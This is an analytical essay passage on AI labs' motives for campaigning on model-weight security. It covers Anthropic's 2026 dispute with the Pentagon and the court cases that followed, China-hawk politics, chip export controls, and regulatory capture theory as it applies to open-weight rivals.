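Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The terms were otherwise permissive, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

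In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that today's models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which leaves it room to accept that use if models improve. It called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, and told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would offer little protection against them.

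Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might take Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He didn't question Anthropic's security. Its clearances and years of campaigning apparently did very little to help it once it disagreed with the Pentagon about terms.

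Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Anthropic said its models would remain available on the terms it had proposed, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do commercial business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and later that day Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a supply-chain risk.

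The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). That article appeared just after a separate government order restricted foreign access to two of those models.

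Anthropic had been told what it stood to lose by refusing. It may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, since the government had never publicly used such a label against an American company. It therefore probably expected to lose something between one contract and several billion dollars.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain if it mainly wanted the contract, because accepting would have changed little in practice. The company had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in the contract. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't see what users asked it or stop them.

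Anthropic may have gained something by refusing. Employees of OpenAI and Google, whom it competes to hire, filed a brief supporting it, and its own staff might have revolted if it had given in. But if these gains motivated the refusal, Anthropic cared more about its standing with researchers than with the Pentagon, which doesn't support the contract explanation. The company also wasn't simply being stubborn about its promises, since it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy that same week.

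### The court cases

The Pentagon had used two different laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an adversary who might sabotage military systems, as the law at issue in her court requires. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

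On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whether or not they mean well. Anthropic couldn't reach a copy of Claude already in use, but it shapes each new version in training, and the Pentagon can't use old versions indefinitely. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

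Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word covered only deceptive and hostile acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law stays in place while the request is pending. Nolan notes that Anthropic warns in its prospectus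 of serious harm to its reputation however the litigation ends.

The judges disagreed about the government's motive, and neither court had to decide Anthropic's. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law made them irrelevant. The evidence in the case is more useful on this point than the rulings, because it includes three months of emails in which Amodei gave the Pentagon's negotiator much the same reasons that he gave the public. People choose their words carefully when they write to the other side in a negotiation, so the emails are less candid than a diary might be, but they show no sign that the public objections were a cover for a dispute about money.

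### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the government cut Anthropic off. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company gives three "red lines" for its technology in classified work:

- No mass domestic surveillance.
- No directing of autonomous weapons.
- No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens.

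OpenAI said its Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes the company as saying that it supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps full control of its safety systems, and involves security-cleared employees. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. It also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labelled a supply-chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

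The Pentagon most likely accepted OpenAI's limits after refusing Anthropic's because the limits weren't the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy". Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so OpenAI's red lines presumably forbid only what the law already forbids. Anthropic wanted a limit on surveillance because it thought the law was out of date. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that its contract holds to the red lines, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". OpenAI announced updates to the agreement the following week.

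OpenAI's practical controls might still do more good than Anthropic's clauses did. A company that runs the model through its own safety systems, with its own staff involved, has some chance of noticing misuse, and Anthropic had no such chance. Outsiders can't judge which arrangement protects the public better without seeing the full contract and knowing something about how the Pentagon uses the models.

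These controls also fit poorly with the Pentagon's stated reason for excluding Anthropic, that the company might interfere with Claude during an operation. By OpenAI's own description, it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic ever had. This supports Lin's view of the government's motive more than the Pentagon's.

### The refusal as evidence about the security campaign

If a lab driven mainly by contracts had a 5% chance of refusing an ultimatum like Hegseth's, and a lab driven mainly by something else had a 40% chance (both numbers are invented), Anthropic's refusal would divide the odds that contracts were its main motive by 8. An observer who started at even odds would end at 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

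OpenAI's acceptance is much weaker evidence. On the same numbers, the two kinds of lab would accept with probabilities 0.95 and 0.6, a ratio of about 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to about 61%. Most labs would have accepted whatever their motive, and a lab that sincerely believed its safeguards were good enough would have had no reason to refuse.

That calculation is about motives in February 2026, but the security campaign began in 2023. The same people ran Anthropic throughout, which is a reason to think contracts weren't its main motive earlier either. Anthropic also had the two limits in its terms from the start of its Pentagon work. But the Pentagon didn't object to them until autumn 2025, so Anthropic gave up nothing by keeping them before then.

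Anthropic had also become far richer. In 2023 it was a start-up with little revenue, and a $200 million award would have mattered a great deal. A company might well have campaigned for security partly to win contracts, even if it could afford to lose them three years later.

Anthropic also still wanted government business after it refused one set of terms. After the designation, it said it would keep providing its models to the Pentagon. In April it offered its Mythos model to government partners and paid for some of the work of using it to secure critical software. Contracts therefore remain a plausible secondary motive for its requests in March 2025, when it was seeking or already had a clearance. They are a poor explanation for its 2023 proposals and don't explain why it wanted binding rules on itself.

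The refusal does little to distinguish between the remaining explanations, because the dispute was about how the American government might use Claude, not about theft. Amodei could object to mass surveillance on principle and still guard Claude's weights for purely commercial reasons.

Contracts explain more of OpenAI's conduct than of Anthropic's. OpenAI got its first large Pentagon award three months after it asked the White House for faster clearances and an easier route to government contracts. Its 2026 agreement depends on employees with security clearances, so it has since used such clearances commercially. But OpenAI promised to protect its model weights in 2023, when it still banned military customers, and the Pentagon award was tiny compared with its ChatGPT revenue. Contracts were probably a real motive for OpenAI's 2025 requests to the government and a minor one for its earlier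 security promises.

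## Fit with hawkish politics on China as the motive

Besides awarding contracts, the federal government can help an AI company through its decisions on which chips Nvidia may sell abroad and whether federal law overrides state AI laws. Both parties include China hawks who are more receptive to a lab that talks about beating China.

Executives may stress China because they believe Chinese theft is dangerous, or because Washington rewards them for stressing it. The speeches the labs have given fit either motive, since an executive who hardly thinks about theft would give senators the same warning as one who fears that Chinese intelligence could steal a frontier model. An executive can also have both motives. Amodei, for example, might fear terrorists and runaway AI most, and still talk about Beijing because it gets him the same security rules.

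A company that believes in the policies it campaigns for should keep asking for them after officials in Washington lose interest, even when that means accepting losses, while an opportunistic company should drop any that have gone out of favour.

### From safety to China

When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, his most urgent warning was about biological attacks. He also asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the models on companies' own servers, so that the United States would keep its lead over other countries. Three years later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* named biological weapons and "autonomous misbehavior" as the dangers that Anthropic had foreseen in 2023 and 2024.

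In July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made rivalry his main argument. His Washington Post article *Who will control the future of AI?* presented a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI and said, "There is no third option". The first of its four proposals was better security, to stop hackers "from stealing key intellectual property such as model weights" and so keep an American-led coalition ahead. The second was more data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed anyway, and the third was clearer rules on exports. Safety came fourth, in a passage about global norms that also recommended talking to China.

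Altman wrote the op-ed under President Biden, before the election was decided, and told Axios that OpenAI would "proudly work with whoever is the next president" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). He can't have adopted the argument just to suit Trump, since it would have been useful whoever won. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted Congress to require safety measures, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), but said the op-ed fell short.

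Amodei made his own case against China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build, more than China could make itself. Smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, roughly what DeepSeek reportedly owned, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion worth. He concluded that export controls, which he called "existentially important", would decide whether the world became "bipolar", with such AI in both the United States and China, or "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies having it.

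That essay doesn't mention biological weapons or the theft of model weights. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and said he didn't see its researchers as "adversaries". If Anthropic was using fear of China to promote weight security or protect its trade secrets, it is strange that Amodei didn't do so in this essay.

OpenAI was blunter in March 2025, when it warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri (2025) quotes this line in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article that criticizes such language. In its submission that month, Google referred more mildly to a "global AI competition".

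In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful actors using AI to seize or keep power were probably a substantially greater worry than small groups using it for destruction. He put the Chinese Communist Party first among the powerful actors. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he called authoritarian governments his "primary concern", with cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly aligned models "secondary", and said he had held these positions for many years. That may be true, but he didn't clearly rank the risks that way in his 2023 testimony.

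Amodei had a legitimate reason to change the order. Before DeepSeek, no Chinese company had been first to show the kind of cost reduction the industry expected each year. But Trump took office the same month DeepSeek released R1, so we can't tell from the date which event Amodei was responding to.

Amodei is fairly open about paying attention to political fashion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some people warned about AI in "off-putting language" in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a backlash. He says that by 2025 and 2026 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities instead, and that warnings now have to "survive changing tides". This suggests he has thought about which reasons officials will accept. But his list of dangerous actors puts democracies second, ahead of other autocracies, because their governments might turn AI on their own people. A lobbyist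 trying to please a democratic government would be unlikely to recommend saying that.

### What changed with the audience

Anthropic's two main requests hardly changed. It asked for stronger weight security and for limits on China's access to chips in 2023, in March 2025 and again in June 2026. Its statements about politicians changed more. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said the Biden administration hadn't taken action that was "decisive or rapid enough" (Chhabra 2025). Five months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, credited America's lead partly to "decisive policy action across the last three presidential administrations", which include Biden's. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in both documents.

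The company also changed its tone about exports. In January 2026 Amodei mocked the idea that America wins by spreading its "tech stack" (its chips and software) around the world. In May the company's paper urged the Trump administration to continue promoting exports of American AI. In June Amodei wrote that people who treat AI as an instrument of trade policy underestimate it. Anthropic didn't contradict itself outright, because the January passage was about selling to China and the May one was mostly about selling to other countries. But the endorsement of export promotion appeared in the paper that seemed most intended to win over the administration.

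*2028* asks the government to close loopholes in chip controls, deter distillation and promote American exports, but it doesn't ask for rules on how labs guard their weights. A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* did propose such rules. It put them under public safety, beside compulsory tests for biological and cyber risks, and left chips to a separate section on geopolitics. A company that was using China to sell weight security would have put the rules in the geopolitics section. Anthropic had come closer to using China this way in its March 2025 letter to the White House, where it argued that a stolen model could defeat the export controls. On the whole, though, rivalry with China explains Anthropic's chip policy much better than its security policy.

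OpenAI's requests changed over time. Before July 2024, Altman had proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In the Post article, that became "just one potential model". Eight months later, OpenAI asked a new administration that favored less regulation for relief from state AI laws. By September 2026, ABC News reported, OpenAI's chief executive was calling for regulation and independent tests before release. The 2025 request looks like an adaptation to the White House, but the 2026 one doesn't, because the president still opposed new rules. The 2026 request may have suited voters and investors, though.

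### Chip controls after the H200 decision

Around the start of 2026, the White House became less hawkish than Anthropic about chip exports to China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China would develop its own chips more slowly if it depended on American ones.

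Amodei attacked the decision in Davos on 20 January, saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Nvidia was one of Anthropic's major investors, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026).

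Three weeks later, on 10 February, he took the argument to Congress, where he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that Warren then announced a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban sales of certain AI chips to China. A House committee had already approved a similar measure over Sacks's objections. That measure would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years.

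Anthropic spoke out about the H200 when it was already arguing with the Pentagon about contract terms, and this annoyed the president's advisers and Nvidia, a big investor in the company. A lab that only wanted the White House's goodwill would have kept quiet. It's hard to say how much Anthropic risked. Nvidia had its own reasons to invest in a large buyer of chips, and investors in general weren't put off, since a funding round a few months later valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

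The episode is weaker evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to please China hawks in general, because Congress had many of them and they liked what Amodei said. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to oppose the sales. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Warren described her bill as a reworked version of an earlier one that would have required chip companies to fill American orders before exporting to China. But OpenAI would gain in the same way, and Altman's 2024 article asked only for "clarity" about export controls. If self-interest were the only motive, we would expect both companies to have campaigned similarly.

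### Turning away Chinese customers

Anthropic has never sold Claude in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies based elsewhere that were more than half Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's *Why Anthropic Is Banning Claude for Companies Linked to China*. The same rule applied to owners from Russia, Iran and North Korea.

In his February 2026 statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If he meant $300 million over a year, that was about 6% of the company's annualized revenue at the time of the change, a larger sacrifice than most of the labs' gestures involved. The loss may have been smaller, because some of those customers came back by other routes. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*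 describes the increasingly sophisticated workarounds that Chinese start-ups and researchers use to reach Claude.

Anthropic also lost at least one researcher over the restriction. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, moved to Google DeepMind after less than a year at Anthropic. According to the newsletter asiabits, he said key reasons were the ban on Chinese-owned subsidiaries and Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation".

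The ban is good evidence that Anthropic cared about something more than that year's sales, but it's difficult to tell what. A company that feared Chinese military use of Claude would accept these losses, and so might one that wanted credit in Washington. Amodei claimed that credit when he mentioned the lost revenue during his quarrel with the Pentagon. A company protecting its trade secrets would also have had a reason to accept them, since a subsidiary in Singapore could have passed Claude's outputs to a parent company in Beijing for distillation.

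### The controls on Anthropic's own models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic said it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, and did so.

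Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had reported such a technique to the White House that day, according to the Stimson Center. Anthropic answered that the technique unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities in only one narrow case, and that it could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government hadn't restricted. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair process set by law.

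The controls lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew them in a letter dated 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it.

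The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release," he wrote, a government will eventually believe you. Chinese news outlets had seen a similar irony earlier in the year, when the Pentagon restricted the company on security grounds. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes their glee and quotes one that called Anthropic a leading promoter of the "China AI threat narrative". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China wanted to keep American models from the British.

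Anthropic didn't choose this loss, so it isn't a costly signal. But it suggests that hawkish language had become a poor way to win favour. If Anthropic had wanted only favour, it would have had reason in June to talk less about foreign threats. In July, Amodei again asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei declined to support it, though it would have pleased some hawks and helped his business.

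Others used China as an argument for releasing the models. While the controls were in force, a Chinese lab published GLM-5.2, an open model that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some AI agent tasks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos saying that Chinese military hackers must be "laughing hilariously" at Americans cutting each other off. Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months. Someone who believes that figure can argue for restricting access to the models, because China is close enough to make good use of them, or for giving them to American defenders at once.

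In September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their models needed regulation, President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Labs could no longer assume that mentioning China would make their safety requests welcome, since the president had used China to dismiss them. If a lab's warnings were mainly meant to fit the administration's politics, it should have stopped talking about catastrophe at this point, but Amodei published another long essay about it in November.

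### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks companies and politicians use rivalry with China mainly to weaken regulation. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should give up safety oversight in order to win the AI race. That belief needs three assumptions, and Abiri disputes them all:

- Moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
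- Regulation slows companies down a lot. He replies that well-designed rules often help innovation, because investors dislike uncertainty about the law.
- Being ahead makes a country safer even without safeguards. He replies that unsafe models help propagandists soon, makers of biological weapons later, and eventually produce systems that nobody controls.

OpenAI's March 2025 submission fits his description well, because it combined a warning about the Chinese Communist Party with a request for relief from state laws. The government encouraged this sort of argument. In a speech at a Paris summit the month before, Vice President Vance had said that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armies and that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

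Hawkish politics on China fits Anthropic badly as a motive. Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that a close race would make companies rush their releases and governments reluctant to regulate, while a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave room for caution. The company has used rivalry with China as a reason for more rules, including rules on itself. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who met Amodei in February 2026, said Amodei believed that if Congress overrode state AI laws, "there has to be something to follow it".

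The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a different complaint, which does apply to Anthropic. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he accuses the company of strategically invoking a state of emergency. According to Ding's research, earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies. If AI takes even ten years, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry. Ding also teases Anthropic for moving its deadline from 2026 to 2028. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic's paper gives 2028 only as a date by which the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. AI has progressed very fast since Ding wrote, which weakens his criticism of the deadline more than his argument that new technologies are slow to change armies. His essay is better as a criticism of Anthropic's certainty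 than as evidence about its motives, because the company could be dogmatic about something it sincerely believes.

Some Chinese commentators think the motive was tactical. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports a claim by the news site 36Kr that Anthropic timed its distillation accusations of February 2026 to help in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic published them on 23 February, the day Hegseth summoned Amodei, but OpenAI and Google had made similar accusations 11 days earlier. Anthropic might still have chosen the date for that reason, but if so it didn't help, because Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products four days later. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted that the *2028* paper, which called for tougher measures against China, came out while Trump was visiting the country. That timing was good for publicity but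 unlikely to please the president.

The labs' best reply to these critics is that much of the Chinese conduct the labs complain about is well documented. Anthropic counted millions of exchanges with distillers, and a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's secrets. *2028* adds that prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that Chinese labs depend on. Some of its other examples are weaker. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, but American law controls the sale of chips and doesn't forbid renting them remotely. None of these cases involves a Chinese spy stealing a frontier model's weights, which is the theft the security campaign is meant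 to prevent.

Documented theft is good evidence that the labs didn't invent the danger, and it also weakens Abiri's first point. If Chinese models caught up partly by distilling American ones, the gap closed so quickly partly because American labs were poorly protected, and better security might make a lead last longer. But theft isn't an argument for deregulation. Abiri accepts that AI creates real threats to national security, and he objects to meeting them with fewer rules.

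Rules on weight security are a good test of this motive because they hinder Chinese spies and also regulate American labs. A company mainly afraid of those spies should want the rules to be compulsory, at least for its competitors and probably for itself. Anthropic asked for compulsory standards in June 2026. In the submission that warned of the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership and protection from state rules on frontier model security. It may have objected only to fifty sets of rules, but it didn't ask for binding federal rules in their place.

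## Rules that would burden open-weight rivals

A company that charges for access to its models loses sales when a competitor gives a similar model away. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* by the security researcher Niels Provos (2026). A customer with enough computers could also download GLM-5.2 and run it without paying Z.ai.

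A law that delayed open-weight models or kept them off the market would greatly benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. The last of the five explanations is that the labs campaigned for security because they hoped it would lead to such a law.

### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that the rules mainly benefit those industries. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated Stigler with the idea ever since.

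Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state:

- Money, such as the "air mail" subsidies that airlines received even if they carried no mail.
- Control over new competitors. The American airline regulator, created in 1938, still hadn't allowed a single new major carrier.
- Help against substitutes. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine.
- Price-fixing, enforced by an official body.

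An industry often prefers barriers to entry over a cash subsidy, because every new entrant would claim a share of the subsidy. Open-weight developers are new competitors of the closed labs and make a substitute for their product, so Stigler's theory implies that the labs would want rules against them.

Stigler tested the theory on trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, which helped protect the roads but also protected the railways from competition. Trucks took business from trains mainly on short journeys, so Stigler expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they explained only about a quarter,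 and the effect of road quality wasn't statistically clear. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

A limit on truck weight looks like a rule about roads. A security rule could likewise burden open-weight developers without mentioning them.

Stigler's critics think he overstated his case. ProMarket lists five weaknesses in his article, starting with the claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory, described by Conversable Economist (2022), in which rules that make people safer can still favour big companies. For example, a requirement to prove that new medicines work is easier for large drug makers to afford than for small ones. A law on AI testing might similarly prevent a pandemic and also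 help OpenAI.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says regulatory capture is easier in AI because innovation is fast, officials know less than the companies, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

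Stigler also noticed that small firms tend to get more from politics than their market share would give them. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Labs often cite exemptions for small developers as a sign of good faith, but legislators like such exemptions anyway, so a lab gives up little by proposing one.

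### What policy experts feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), studied capture in American AI policy through 17 interviews, which Wei held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, most of them in the United States. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. It counted an outcome as capture only if industry influence produced a policy against the public interest, so a lab that persuades lawmakers to adopt a good rule hasn't captured them.

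Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they weren't trying to shield them from competition. The other said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

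More worryingly, a former congressional staffer said that a large company may ask lawmakers to turn its existing practices into law, which spares it further spending and forces its competitors to catch up. Interviewees also worried about companies setting the agenda, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 as examples of company standards that lawmakers might copy.

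These interviews show what informed outsiders thought in early 2024, before DeepSeek's success. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn billions of dollars, so the first doubter's reason no longer holds. The second doubter's reason is also weaker, because Chinese companies have come close to the frontier and given their models away.

The study also describes lobbying in favor of open source. Companies told officials that open source drove economic growth, and some pushed for a broad open-source exemption from the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of regulatory capture were sincere, because the companies making them had interests of their own.

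Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on a broader base of evidence in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searching news articles about major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They found 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares AI companies' methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. But a company can use the same methods to get strict rules or to avoid them, so we can't tell from this finding which the labs wanted.

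### When a security rule reaches open models

A duty to guard model weights falls mainly on closed labs, which have to protect a model for as long as they sell it, on machines connected to their customers. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to guard them only until release.

A security rule could favour open-weight developers over closed labs. In a hypothetical case, guarding a model costs $20 million a month. A closed lab that sells its model for 18 months would pay $360 million, while an open-weight developer that publishes its model after three months would pay $60 million.

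A law could also make developers liable for disasters their models help to cause. If damages are $25 billion and safeguards keep the closed lab's chance of such a case down to 0.2%, its expected liability is $50 million, which raises its total to $410 million. If the open developer's chance is 2%, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, its expected liability is $500 million, which raises its total to $560 million. A licence requirement could be worse for the open developer, because a regulator might refuse the licence, and a ban on publishing would end that part of its business.

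Most of the labs' security requests would not burden rivals for publishing their weights. The 2023 White House commitments left companies free to publish. Two-party control, security clearances and classified warnings don't burden published models either. Chip controls and action against distillation do slow Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights, but they would slow a Chinese lab that kept its weights private just as much.

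Three of the labs' other proposals come closer to the line or cross it:

- In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI said that month that open-source projects below a high threshold should escape such rules.
- In March 2025 Anthropic asked that the government be able to test powerful models, including openly released ones. A test alone doesn't stop anyone from publishing, but it gives officials a reason to.
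- In June 2026 Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposed compulsory outside evaluation. Courts could fine developers, pause future releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Mandatory testing can burden open-weight developers more than closed ones, even if the same rules apply to both. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can filter requests or restrict access. An open-weight developer can't rely on these measures because users can remove them, so it has to make the model itself safe or keep the weights private.

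Licences and release tests aren't really measures to secure model weights, though. A lab that wanted to hurt open-weight competitors would have gained very little from the classified briefings and secure data centres that the labs spent so much effort on. That motive more plausibly explains Anthropic's campaign for testing than its campaign against theft.

### Sacks's charge and Clark's answer

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a speech he had given at an AI safety conference in Berkeley. In the preamble, Clark (2025) wrote that something "fiendishly complex" happens inside AI systems, that people can neither fully explain nor predict it, and that he found this very scary.

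David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, responded the next day by accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. He also claimed that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

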